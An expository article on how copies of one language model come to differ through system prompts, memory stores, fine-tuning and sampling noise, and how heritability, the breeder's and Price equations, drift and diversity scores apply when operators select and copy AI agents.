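# How copies of one AI model come to differ: prompts, memory, fine-tuning and sampling noise as sources of variation

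## What is a copy of a model, and where can two copies differ?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. In training, a developer adjusts the program's weights, which are billions of numbers, until it predicts well how text continues. After that the weights stay fixed, and many people can run the model at the same time, one to answer customers' letters, another to write code. Every run uses the same weights, so the runs are copies of one model in a fairly strict sense.

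Copies of one model behave differently because their operators (the people or companies that run them) give them different instructions, they build up different records of past work, some receive further training, and chance affects the text they generate. These four sources of variation differ in how large their effects are, how long they last and whether a new copy inherits them. Duration and inheritance matter for how a population of AI agents might change over time. Selection, in which some agents survive and get copied and others do not, can change a population only through differences that persist and pass to new copies.

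### The parts of an agent

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, the weights determine a probability for every token that could come next. The software that runs the model picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A one-page letter takes several hundred steps.

The context is all the text that a model receives before it answers. A model retains nothing from one call to the next. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory designs, calls this statelessness. If an assistant appears to remember last week's conversation, software has put text about it into the context.

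An agent is a model together with the software that lets it act over many steps. Its context usually opens with a system prompt, which contains instructions that apply to every task. The part of the system prompt that assigns a character, background or disposition is the persona. Many agents also have a memory store, which is text that the agent saves from its own experience and reads back later. The store can grow far larger than the context, so the software searches it and inserts only the entries relevant to the current task. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) represents the assembled prompt as a concatenation of system instructions, retrieved memory and current task. Tools are programs that the agent can call by writing a request, for instance to look up an order or issue a refund, and their results come back as text.

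In simulations of societies built from language-model agents, the agents differ mainly in their prompts and memory. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) reviewed such simulations in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* and found that most use a frozen model, with a separate session and separate prompts for each agent, and that further training is less common.

### Behaviour as a random draw

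All of this fits into one expression:

output ~ p(output | weights, context, sampling settings)

The sign ~ means that the output is a random draw from the distribution on the right, and the bar means "given". The sampling settings include the temperature, which makes the random choice among tokens flatter or more concentrated. Luo and colleagues use a more detailed version, in which the agent's action at step t is a draw from

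π_θ(a_t | I, o_t, m_t), with m_t = Retrieve(M, o_t)

where θ stands for the weights, I for the system prompt, o_t for what the agent observes at that step, M for the whole memory store and m_t for the entries that the search returns. The second formula has a consequence that is easy to miss. What an agent retrieves depends on what it is looking at, so two agents with different memory stores can act exactly alike until a task comes along that calls up an entry only one of them has.

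Since the model generates one token at a time, the probability of a whole answer y₁, y₂, …, yₙ is a product:

p(y₁ | w, c) × p(y₂ | w, c, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | w, c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

with w for the weights, c for the context and the sampling settings left out. Each chosen token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next probabilities. A chance difference early in an answer therefore steers everything after it.

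The four sources now have their places. A different system prompt changes the context, and so does a different memory. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a copy, changes the weights. Sampling noise leaves both alone: the distribution is the same and the draw comes out differently. (An operator could also set a different temperature for each copy, or give one of them an extra tool. Comparisons of the four sources have to hold these things equal.)

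### Three copies and one complaint

Suppose an online shop runs three copies of one model, called A, B and C. All three have empty memory stores and the same system prompt, which contains the shop's rule on faulty goods: a refund within 30 days of purchase, a repair or replacement after that, and exceptions where they seem fair. Each copy receives the same letter from a customer who wants her money back because her coffee grinder broke after 34 days.

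The three replies can still differ when nothing has been changed. Suppose each copy has written "We would like to offer you a", and the next token is "replacement" with probability 0.6, "refund" with 0.3 and "repair" with 0.1 (invented numbers). All three copies then choose the same word with probability 0.6³ + 0.3³ + 0.1³ = 0.244, or about one time in four. Each copy continues its letter from the word it chose.

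Real agents show the same thing on similar work. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built 507 simulated office tasks, including refunds, changed bookings and insurance claims, and had each model attempt every task twenty times with the same prompts and tools. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of attempts but succeeded all twenty times on only 47.53% of the tasks. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once and 10.93% every time, so on roughly 78% of them the outcome changed from one run to another. Some of that variation comes from the simulated customer, which was also a language model and could vary its replies after a fixed opening request.

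Identical total scores can hide this variation. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test on customer records, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 tasks in each of two rounds, but the outcomes of 30 tasks changed between rounds.

Suppose the shop's owner now adds a persona to B's system prompt, describing B as an old-fashioned shopkeeper who would rather lose a sale than a customer. At the same point in the letter, "refund" might now have a probability of 0.7. B may still offer a replacement this time, and A may still offer a refund. The persona has changed how often B gives each reply, so we would need to compare many letters, say a hundred from each copy, to see the difference.

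In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of twenty agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their system prompts. The same model had written these prompts by rewording a common ancestor ("You are an AI assistant for an arithmetic-answering service", followed by an instruction to submit the answer with a tool). All twenty agents received the same arithmetic problem in each round and had no memory or feedback, so any lasting differences between them must come from the wording of their prompts.

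C differs from A in its memory. It doesn't have B's persona, but it has notes from a month of work at the shop. One note records that this grinder has a faulty motor and that the manufacturer reimburses the shop. If the customer's letter names the grinder, the search will probably find the note, and C will probably refund her. If she writes only that "the thing I bought" has stopped working, the search may miss the note, in which case C will answer much as A does.

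Prompt and memory both reach the model as text in its context. They count as separate sources of variation partly because the operator writes the prompt while the agent writes most of the memory, and partly because researchers can change each one independently. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) had fifty agents with fixed personas and self-written memories talk to one another for days, then swapped either the persona or the memory between saved agents. On a battery of personality measures, each kind of swap moved the recipient about 60% of the way toward the donor. All twenty pairs in that comparison involved the same donor, an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, so the figure may not hold for agents with milder personas. The two sources also become less separate over time, because an agent's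 persona influences what it does and what it records, so a difference in prompts gradually produces a difference in memories.

Last, suppose we empty C's store and train A further on a few thousand of the shop's old letters, in which the staff mostly refused late refunds. A now has different weights and will tend to refuse late refunds even when its context matches the others' word for word. A developer can do this by adjusting all the weights, or by freezing them and training an adapter, a small set of weights added to the original ones. Li and colleagues used both methods on their office tasks. Training all the weights of Qwen3.8-27B raised its success rate from 51.70% to 60.78%, and training an adapter for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B raised its rate from 5.65% to 13.33%.

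### Identical weights and a shared base

After that training, A no longer runs on the same weights as B and C. All three are same-base agents, meaning they descend from one base model, but only B and C are identical-weight agents, meaning they run on exactly the same weights. Any lasting difference between identical-weight agents has to be in text that somebody could read, while a difference between same-base agents may be in the weights, which nobody can read like text.

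The two kinds are still worth studying together, because copies with different adapters share nearly all their weights, and one server can hold the base model in memory and switch adapters from request to request. In *Disentangling Topology and Diversity in Multi-Agent LLMs for Multilingual Low-Resource Emotion Detection*, Shernazarov, Basnayake and colleagues (2026) varied one source of difference at a time. Three agents labelled the emotions in short texts in nine languages and settled each label by majority vote. In one version the agents differed only in the random seed (the number that starts the random draws), in another they had different prompts, and in a third they had different adapters on the same frozen base. With Qwen2.5-14B as the base, the votes scored 40.66, 40.71 and 52.83 out of 100, respectively. The adapters had been trained on 11,214 labelled examples, which made those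 agents better at the task as well as different from one another, so the scores don't measure how different each source makes the agents.

Where memory ends and fine-tuning begins also depends on how an engineer builds the agent. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes between memory stored as text, in the weights, and in the model's internal states. If C's month of experience went into an adapter instead of a file of notes, C would differ from B in its weights.

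### What a new copy receives

*How to Count AIs* (2026), on legal liability for AI agents, lists three things "copying an agent" can mean: copying the weights alone, the weights with the system prompt, or the entire conversation so far. Alisch and colleagues saved the fullest kind of copy. Each archive held the persona prompt, memory store, conversation history and chat settings, and the researchers could restart the agent from it on the same model.

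| Source | What it changes | Who sets it | How long it lasts | Does a new copy get it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Context | The operator, or a model that rewrites prompts | Until someone edits it | If the copier includes the prompt |
| Memory store | Context | Mostly the agent, through its notes | While the entry stays in the store and searches find it | Only if the copier includes the store |
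| Fine-tuning | Weights | Whoever trains the copy | Until further training, or removal of the adapter | Yes, with the weights or the adapter file |
| Sampling noise | Only the draw | Nobody | One answer, unless something records it | No, unless something has recorded it |

The exception in the last row occurs when a copy saves the result of a random draw to memory. Suppose copy B, with no persona and an empty store, happens to draw "refund" and then notes that it refunds grinders up to 35 days old. That note will influence B's later replies, and anyone who copies B with its memory store will copy the note too. The ten simulated worlds of Alisch and colleagues started with identical personas, memories and schedules, and differed only because of sampling and the resulting timing of the agents' turns. Each agent could then build up a different history in every world.

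Philosophers have asked which of these things is the individual. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses David Chalmers's taxonomy, which distinguishes the model, the hardware running it, the model as it runs in a single conversation, and a thread of such runs in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. For questions about variation and inheritance, the useful unit is the bundle of weights, system prompt and memory store. None of Chalmers's four quite fits, because an agent with a memory store carries information from one conversation into the next without continuing the conversation.

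It can be hard to establish from outside that two copies have the same weights. Pilgrim and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 over the internet and relied on Anthropic's statement that the underlying model stays constant for its lifetime. That statement may well be accurate, but an outsider can't verify it. Alisch and colleagues ran an open model on their own machines and checked the weights with a digital fingerprint. Their reason was that commercial providers identify models by name and update them without notice.

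### Different agents or different situations

Two copies that do different jobs will act differently even if they are identical. Suppose A and B are identical again, and both grant 10% of late refund requests and 90% of punctual ones. If 80 of A's 100 requests are late and only 20 of B's 100 are, A will refund 26 customers and B will refund 74. A manager who looked only at the totals would wrongly conclude that B is more generous.

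The expression for behaviour does not prevent this mistake, because it includes both the system prompt and the customer's letter in the context. The system prompt and the memory store belong to the agent because they stay with it from task to task. The letter is part of the situation, since it comes with only one task. To find a difference between agents, a researcher has to give them the same tasks and repeat each task many times, so that sampling noise is not mistaken for a difference between them.

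Repeating a task is also easily confused with varying it. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on ten versions of each of 33 types of office task, keeping the operation the same but changing the records. This shows whether an agent can handle every version of a task, but isolating the randomness between runs requires repeating an identical version.

Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, measured consistency both within one task and across tasks, using about 9,000 runs of programming agents. They described each run by features such as its length and the share of steps spent on editing, then scored how similar the runs were in the way those features predicted success, with 1 for identical profiles. A Llama-405B agent scored 0.348 across repeated attempts at one task and 0.071 across all its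 tasks, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.807 and 0.833. These models are old, and the Llama agents shared a software framework that may explain part of the gap between the two models. Still, the Llama result shows that an agent can behave fairly consistently on one problem but with almost no consistency across problems.

The choice of tasks also matters because B's generous persona will make a large difference to letters that arrive on day 34 but almost none to letters that arrive on day 5, when the rule grants the refund anyway. If a test included only claims sent on time, A and B would look like the same agent.

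## Which differences between copies can selection use?

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) gives three conditions under which selection changes a population. Individuals differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation). Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction). Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). Lewontin required no particular mechanism of inheritance, and he expected the same result whether the resemblance came from genes or from culture. A system prompt that an operator copies from one agent to the next would therefore qualify as a mechanism of inheritance.

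Suppose the shop's owner now runs many agents, regularly deletes the ones with the worst customer ratings and replaces them with copies of the best. If generous agents get better ratings and their copies are generous too, the population becomes more generous. This counts as selection even though a person does the choosing. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) holds that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. He also does not require variation to be random, so selection can act on prompts that a language model has rewritten to improve them.

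Godfrey-Smith corrects Lewontin's wording on heredity by pointing out that offspring must inherit the trait, but not necessarily the advantage it gave. If tall individuals have more offspring this year and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height brings no advantage from then on. He also points out that the speed of reproduction can matter as much as the number of offspring. Suppose every agent leaves exactly two copies, but agents with one prompt take a day to do so and agents with another take two days. After six days, a founder with the first prompt has 64 descendants and a founder with the second has 8.

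### Variance between agents and within agents

To apply these conditions to copies of a model, we need to separate lasting differences from luck. Suppose each agent answers the same set of letters several times and customers rate every attempt. The score of agent i on attempt j is

z_ij = μ + b_i + e_ij

where μ is the average of the whole population, b_i is the lasting difference between agent i and that average, and e_ij is the luck of the particular attempt. The between-agent variance, V_B, is the variance of the b's, and the within-agent variance, V_W, is the variance of the e's. Agents with the same weights, prompt and memory have V_B = 0, however different their letters look.

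Repeatability is the share of total variance that lies between agents, V_B/(V_B + V_W). Researchers on animal behaviour estimate it by observing each animal several times. *Exploiting animal personality to reduce chronic stress in captive fish populations* reports a repeatability of 0.56 for the time that 24 zebrafish spent in the middle of a tank over six trials. *Repeatability and Predictability of Calf Feeding Behaviors* cites a summary of 759 estimates from 114 studies, which found a mean of 0.37. So even among animals with different genes and histories, most of the variation between single observations usually comes from within the individual.

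Averaging over repeated trials reduces the luck. If an agent's score is its average over n independent trials, the variance due to luck falls to V_W/n, and the repeatability of that average is

V_B/(V_B + V_W/n).

With V_B = 4 and V_W = 12, this is 0.25 for one trial and 0.75 for nine, and it approaches 1 as the number of trials grows. With V_B = 0, it is 0 for any number of trials.

A repeatable difference may still not pass to an agent's copies. *Determinants of male floating behaviour and floater reproduction in a threatened population*, a study of the hihi, a New Zealand bird, separates heritability, the share of variance due to genes that offspring can inherit, from the effects of an environment that stays the same for an individual across all observations. Both make an animal's behaviour repeatable, but only the genetic effects pass to its young. For agents, the equivalent of that constant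 environment is a memory store that the operator doesn't copy, or a permanent assignment to easy customers. Suppose prompts account for 1 of the 4 units of V_B and memory for the other 3. Repeatability on one trial is 4/16, or 0.25. If the operator copies only the prompt, heritability is 1/16, or about 0.06.

Heritability can also be defined without reference to genes, as the slope of the line that best predicts the offspring's trait from the parent's. *An Exact Form of the Breeder's Equation* (Heywood, 2005) treats the ratio of variances as an approximation to this slope. An experimenter can measure the slope directly by scoring the parents, copying them, scoring the copies and fitting a line.

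The slope for a whole population can mislead if the most successful agents copy badly. Godfrey-Smith gives an example with three short parents and three tall ones. Five of them have one child each, of the same height as the parent. The sixth, who is tall, has four tall children and three short ones. Tall parents have more children than short parents, and their children are taller on average, yet half of the children are tall, the same share as among the parents. The same could happen if the shop's best agent owed its ratings to a memory store that isn't copied with it.

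### How much better are the copies?

The breeder's equation combines heritability with the strength of selection:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the chosen parents' average minus the whole population's average. R, the response, is the offspring's average minus the population's average before selection. h² is heritability (the square is a convention). The textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* gives a version for clones, in which parents pass on their whole genome and all of the genetic variance counts. The same applies when an operator faithfully copies an agent's weights, prompt and memory, so heritability equals repeatability.

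If scores follow a bell curve and the operator copies the top quarter of a large population, S is about 1.27 standard deviations. This multiple is the selection intensity, i. Putting the parts together gives

R = i × V_B/√(V_B + V_W/n).

If V_B is again 4 and V_W is 12, and the owner tries each agent once, the total variance is 16 and the standard deviation is 4. The chosen agents therefore score 1.27 × 4 = 5.08 points above average. Heritability is 0.25, so three quarters of that lead is luck, and their copies will average 0.25 × 5.08 = 1.27 points above the old population.

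With nine trials per agent, the variance of the averages is 4 + 12/9 = 5.33 and the standard deviation is 2.31. The chosen agents lead by less than before, 2.93 points, but heritability is 0.75, so their copies improve by more, 2.20 points. More trials could not raise this improvement above 1.27 × 2 = 2.54 points, because the standard deviation of the lasting differences is 2.

If V_B = 0, the agents are identical and only sampling noise separates their scores. On one trial the standard deviation is √12 = 3.46, and the top quarter leads by 4.40 points. Heritability is zero, so copies of the winners are no better than average. An owner who saw only the winners' scores would have trouble telling this lead from the 5.08-point lead of agents that do differ. A second trial of the same winners would distinguish the two cases, because identical agents would fall back to the average and agents that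 differ would keep about a quarter of their lead.

When the total number of trials is fixed, testing many agents once can work better than testing fewer agents repeatedly. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* considers a breeder who can make 500 measurements and must keep at least 50 parents. Measuring 500 individuals once lets the breeder keep the best tenth, a selection intensity of 1.75. Measuring 100 individuals five times means keeping half of them, an intensity of 0.79. With V_B = 4 and V_W = 12, the response is 1.75 under the first plan and about 1.25 under the second. The two plans give about the same response only when repeatability is close to zero. The comparison assumes that the operator has 500 different agents to try, since 500 runs of one prompt are repeated trials of the same agent.

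Selection among faithful copies also uses up the variation it depends on, which the same chapter gives as the weakness of selecting clones. Suppose an operator can rank twenty different agents without error and each round replaces the population with four copies of each of the top five. The first round leaves five kinds of agent. In the second round, the top five are the four copies of the best kind and one copy of the next best. In the third round, all five are of the best kind, so V_B falls to zero. Any further change needs a mutation operator, a procedure such as rewriting prompts that alters what a new agent inherits.

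### Selection and transmission

The breeder's equation assumes that copies don't tend to differ from their parents in one direction. The Price equation, named after George Price, drops that assumption:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The left side is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. On the right, w is the number of copies an agent leaves divided by the population average, z is the agent's trait value, and Δz is the average difference between its copies and itself. The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when agents with high trait values leave more copies. The other term, the transmission term, is the average change from parent to copy, weighted by the number of copies each parent leaves.

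The equation follows from the definition of an average. The new average is the mean of w(z + Δz), because each parent contributes w shares of copies with trait z + Δz. Subtracting the old average, the mean of z, leaves two terms. The first is the mean of wz minus the mean of z, which equals the covariance of w and z because w averages 1. The second is the mean of wΔz. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, stresses that the equation is only a notation for describing change and assumes nothing about how the values change. It therefore holds for any population, but it can't predict anything until somebody supplies the two terms.

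When z is the observed score, the identical agents tried once have a selection term of +4.40 and a transmission term of −4.40, because only the winners were copied and the copies didn't inherit their luck. With V_B = 4, the terms are +5.08 and −3.81, which add up to the same 1.27 as before. If z is instead the long-run average, the selection term is 1.27 and the transmission term is zero. When scores are noisy, a large selection term can therefore come with little or no improvement in the copies.

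Transmission can also introduce mutations. A model that rewrites prompts might make each one a little more cautious than the last, and the population would then become more cautious without any selection. Such a bias can also hide selection. Godfrey-Smith describes an example by the philosopher Robert Brandon in which twelve individuals differ in wealth. The richer ones have more offspring, and wealth has a heritability of 0.74. Yet the next generation has exactly the same distribution of wealth, because offspring tend to be poorer than their parents by just enough to cancel the effect of selection.

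A neutral control can detect this kind of bias. It keeps copying and mutation but makes survival random, so the selection term averages zero and any consistent trend comes from transmission. Pilgrim and colleagues included one in their market experiment for this reason.

### Copying agents and copying outputs

So far the operator has copied agents, but an operator could also keep the best letters and send them again. Philosophers of biology distinguish a replicator, which gets copied, from an interactor, which deals with the environment and succeeds or fails there (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Units and Levels of Selection*). When the operator copies agents, the letters that customers judge are the interactors, and the prompt and memory behind them are the replicators. A lucky phrase in a letter can get the agent copied, but the copy doesn't inherit the phrase. If the operator copies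 letters instead, each letter is both interactor and replicator, so a lucky phrase is copied with the rest of the text.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) use this second kind of population in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* to study traits that training changes unintentionally. Each member is a pair of a prompt and an answer, and a training step changes how probable each pair is. The transmission term is zero for any trait that can be identified from the text alone, because a flattering answer is flattering whichever version of the model produces it.

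Luck that an agent records in memory falls between the two. If each note shifts the agent's later average by half the luck in that attempt, and the owner copies the notes, half the luck becomes heritable. For agents that started out identical, the response is then half of 4.40, or 2.20.

| What the next generation receives (top quarter chosen) | Response with V_B = 4, V_W = 12 | Response with V_B = 0, V_W = 12 |
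|---|---|---|
| Agents, after one trial | 1.27 | 0 |
| Agents, after nine trials | 2.20 | 0 |
| Agents with notes that keep half the luck, after one trial | 3.18 | 2.20 |
| The outputs themselves, after one trial | 5.08 | 4.40 |

The outputs do much better, but a saved letter is useful only for the situation it answers. The owner can reuse it if another customer writes about a broken grinder after 34 days, but not if one writes about a lost parcel. A better agent keeps its advantage on every task where its prompt or memory matters. Saved outputs can also contain mistakes that customers happened to like, and copying preserves those too.

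### Chance in small populations

Drift is change caused by chance in which agents get copied. Suppose the owner picks five of twenty agents by lot and makes four copies of each. With V_B = 4, the population's average would shift up or down with a standard deviation of √(4/5 × 15/20), or about 0.77 points. That is more than half of the 1.27 points expected from selection on one trial. If the owner picked 500 agents out of 2,000, the standard deviation would be about 0.08 points.

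Sampling noise contributes to drift even though copies don't inherit it. When one trial decides which agents survive and three quarters of the variance in scores is luck, an agent with a good prompt can happen to give a bad answer and be eliminated along with its prompt. Noise can change the population in this way only if the agents differ in something heritable, because otherwise the next generation inherits the same traits whichever agents survive.

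When survival is random, all but one lineage eventually die out unless new founders arrive. With twenty founders, each has a one in twenty chance of becoming the ancestor of the whole population. In the neutral control of Pilgrim and colleagues, where no lineage had an advantage, an average of 6.7 of the twenty founding lineages remained after 25 rounds.

A small advantage may make little difference to these odds. In organisms that carry two copies of each gene, chance largely determines a gene's fate when 4N|s| is much smaller than 1, where N is the effective population size and s is the gene's proportional advantage (Walsh 2016, *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*). Agents carry one copy of their prompt, so the comparable quantity is 2N|s|, which is 0.4 for twenty agents and an advantage of 1%. The standard approximation then gives the better prompt about a 6% chance of taking over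 from a single agent, compared with 5% for a prompt with no advantage.

Drift can also look like selection. If agents with long prompts leave more copies by chance, prompt length covaries positively with copying, and the change falls under the selection term of the Price equation. Godfrey-Smith argues that only a causal condition can separate the two cases: differences in the trait must be part of the reason some individuals leave more offspring. In an experiment, replicate populations provide evidence about this, because selection should move the trait in the same direction in most of them, whereas drift should raise it in some and lower it in others.

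### Traits that change together

Even consistent change in a trait doesn't show that anyone selected for it. When individuals with more of one trait tend to have more of another, selection on one can change both. Pilgrim and colleagues take this idea from 1983 work by Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold. They found a correlation of 0.82 between their agents' accuracy and the number of tokens the agents used.

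Walsh describes a fruit fly experiment that shows how large the side effect can be. For 25 generations, researchers bred one line from the flies with the most abdominal bristles and another from the flies with the fewest. The two lines ended with averages of 33.4 and 2.4 abdominal bristles. They also averaged 26.4 and 12.8 bristles on the side of the thorax, although the researchers had not selected for those.

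For two traits, the calculation is

R₁ = V₁β₁ + Cβ₂

where R₁ is the response in the first trait, V₁ its heritable variance and C the heritable covariance between the two. Each β measures how strongly one trait affects reproduction when the other stays fixed. If the first trait has no effect of its own, β₁ is zero, but the trait still changes by Cβ₂. In the shop, suppose that agents whose long-run rating is one point higher also write letters that are five words longer on average. Selection on ratings after one trial raises them by 1.27 points, and the copies' letters become about six words longer, even if customers don't care about length.

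The covariance has to be heritable. Walsh notes that a correlation between two observed traits may come entirely from the environment, in which case the chosen parents stand out in both traits but the side effect doesn't reach their offspring. Sampling noise can produce such a correlation among identical agents. When the model happens to write out its calculation, its answer is longer and more likely to be correct. An operator who picks correct attempts will therefore tend to pick long ones, but the copies' answers will be no longer or more accurate than before. Averaging each trait over many attempts before correlating the traits removes most of this effect. Pilgrim and colleagues averaged over each agent's lifetime, which works less well for agents that lasted only a few rounds.

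### Why a diversity score is not enough

Researchers often measure how varied a set of texts is without considering which agent wrote each one. A common method is to use a model to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and then average the distances between pairs of embeddings.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that is easier to interpret. It starts from a table K that contains the similarity of every pair of items, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. Divide the table by the number of items and compute its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, which are non-negative and add up to 1. The score is

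exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

If items are identical within each group and completely different between groups, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the total. When the groups are equally large, the score is the number of groups, so sets with two, four and eight kinds of letter score 2, 4 and 8. The average dissimilarity of the same sets is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, so it rises less each time the number of kinds doubles.

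The ordinary Vendi score gives little weight to a single unusual item, although one unusual agent may be enough for selection to act on. A set of nineteen identical items and one completely different item scores about 1.22. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the measure to a family with an adjustable parameter q, where q = 1 gives the original score. Small values of q give more weight to rare items, and very large values make the score depend mainly on duplicates. The same twenty items score about 1.85 at q = 0.1 and 1.05 in the limit of large q.

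None of these scores separates V_B from V_W. Suppose all the agents in one population are identical, and each writes one of four very different letters at random, with equal probability. Another population has four equally common kinds of agent, and each kind always writes its own letter. A large sample of letters from either population has a Vendi score close to 4 and an average dissimilarity close to 0.75. Selection could make one letter universal in the second population but could change nothing in the first.

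Recording which agent wrote each letter solves this. In the first population, a large sample of letters from a single agent also scores about 4, while in the second it scores 1. Each agent's sample must be large, because a single letter always scores 1, however noisy the agent is. Distances allow the same comparison. For replies to the same task, the average squared distance between embeddings is 2(V_B + V_W) for two different agents and 2V_W for two replies from one agent, with the variances summed over all the numbers in the embedding. Half the difference between these averages is V_B. With the values used above, the averages are 32 and 24, which gives a V_B of 4.

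Even then, an embedding reflects any change in the text, including greetings and turns of phrase that may not affect which agents get copied. It also doesn't show whether a lasting difference comes from a prompt that the operator copies or from a memory store that isn't copied. To find out, the experimenter has to copy the agents and measure the copies.

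## How much do copies differ through sampling noise alone?

Copies with the same weights, prompt and memory have no lasting differences. Any variation in their answers to the same input is within-agent variance, V_W, which depends partly on settings the operator controls, mainly the temperature.

### Temperature and truncation

At each step the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the logits into probabilities with the formula

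p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

where z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature. The odds of token i against token j are exp((z_i − z_j)/T), so halving the temperature squares the odds. For three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the formula gives these values:

| Temperature | Probabilities of the three tokens | Chance that two copies pick the same token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.77 |
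| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 0.39 |

A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and most of them would be nonsense at any point in a text. Each of these is very unlikely, but together they can have enough probability to spoil a long answer, especially at a high temperature. Most software therefore discards unlikely tokens before it draws one.

Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales them. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, the top two tokens in the example add up to 0.91, so top-p drops the third and rescales the first two to 0.73 and 0.27. Min-p sampling sets the cutoff as a fraction of the top token's probability. With a min-p of 0.1, the cutoff in the example is 0.067, so the third token stays in. If the top token had a probability of 0.95, the cutoff would be 0.095 and no other token could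 reach it.

Truncation limits how much variety a higher temperature can add. As T grows, the tokens left after truncation approach equal probability, but no new tokens become available. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Hivemind*, applied top-p first and then raised the temperature for the remaining tokens. For most of the small open models they tried, raising T above 4 added little variety to the answers, with or without a self-chosen persona.

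### Differences at temperature 0

At temperature 0 the software takes the token with the highest logit. Two runs with the same context should then match word for word, but sometimes they don't.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, then adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

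A server usually processes requests from many users in one batch, and the size of the batch can change how the hardware splits up and orders its sums. The logits for a customer's letter may therefore depend very slightly on how many other people are using the model. This matters only when two tokens are almost tied, but a long answer contains many tokens, and changing one is enough to make the answer different. A developer who runs the model on its own machines can choose routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, though these are usually slower. A customer of a commercial provider normally can't choose the routines.

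### How one token redirects a long task

Suppose two copies are answering the same prompt and, as long as their answers so far are identical, have a 99% chance of choosing the same next token. The chance that the answers are still identical after 300 tokens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At that rate, two answers of about a page will almost always differ somewhere.

Most of these splits affect only the wording. One copy of the shop's assistant writes "sorry" where another writes "we apologise", and both offer a replacement. The consequences are larger when the split affects an action, because the result of the action also enters the context. If one copy starts by looking up the order and another by asking for the receipt, they will be reading different text from then on. The second copy may get stuck if the customer has thrown her receipt away. When each copy starts a new conversation with the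 original context, they have the same probabilities again.

### Twenty-two cars with the same driver

In *Sustained Heterogeneity*, Qi and Guan (2026) put identical copies into a setting where small differences can build up. They simulated 22 cars on a circular road 230 metres long, all driven by GLM-4-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Every car had the same Chinese-language prompt, which described a steady driver who keeps to about 30 km/h and never hits the car ahead. Twice a second, the model received the car's speed, the gap in front, the speed of the car ahead and the trend over the last five seconds. It replied with a change of speed between −2 and +2 metres per second. A separate program limited the acceleration and braked in emergencies. The cars had no other memory and could not communicate. The default temperature was 0.6, and a run of 300 simulated seconds took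 13,200 calls to the model.

The design follows a 2008 experiment in which Sugiyama and colleagues asked 22 people to drive around a track of the same length. Stop-and-go waves formed although nothing blocked the road, and they formed in the simulation too. The simulated cars averaged 5.44 m/s, with a standard deviation of 2.12 m/s across all cars and moments. When a standard car-following formula drove every car instead, the average was 7.81 m/s and the standard deviation was below 0.001.

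Two of the control runs tested lasting differences and noise separately. In one, the formula controlled the cars without noise, but each car had its own preferred following distance. The standard deviation stayed below 0.001 m/s. In the other, the cars shared one formula and received random jolts to their acceleration, and the standard deviation reached only 0.157 m/s. The large waves appeared only when the model chose the speeds.

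Qi and Guan computed two spreads to separate lasting differences from noise. The per-agent spread is the standard deviation, across cars, of each car's average speed change. The per-call spread is the standard deviation of the cars' speed changes at a single moment, averaged over time. In seven runs, the per-call spread was between 1.0 and 4.8 times the per-agent spread.

Most of the per-agent spread may be luck, although it looks like moderate lasting differences between the cars. If each car made n independent decisions, identical cars would have a ratio of about √n. The measurements covered only the first 2 to 22 seconds of each run. Two runs were measured for 4 seconds, or 8 decisions per car, and had ratios of 2.7 and 2.5, close to the √n of 2.8. The run with the highest ratio, 4.8, was measured for 22 seconds, for which √n is 6.6. This shortfall need not mean lasting differences either,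 because each car's decisions depend on its recent history and so are not independent.

Two runs had a ratio of 1.0, with both spreads tiny, at 0.011 m/s in one run and 0.004 m/s in the other. A ratio of 1.0 normally suggests that the cars differed consistently, but the two spreads are also exactly equal if a single car changes its speed once while the others hold steady.

Comparing the same car across runs gives clearer evidence. Qi and Guan checked whether each of 22 cars tended to speed up or slow down in five runs with different random seeds, and none kept the same tendency in all five. Identical agents should produce this result. If every tendency were a coin toss, a car would keep the same tendency in all five runs with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16. We would then expect one or two consistent cars out of 22, and none about 24% of the time.

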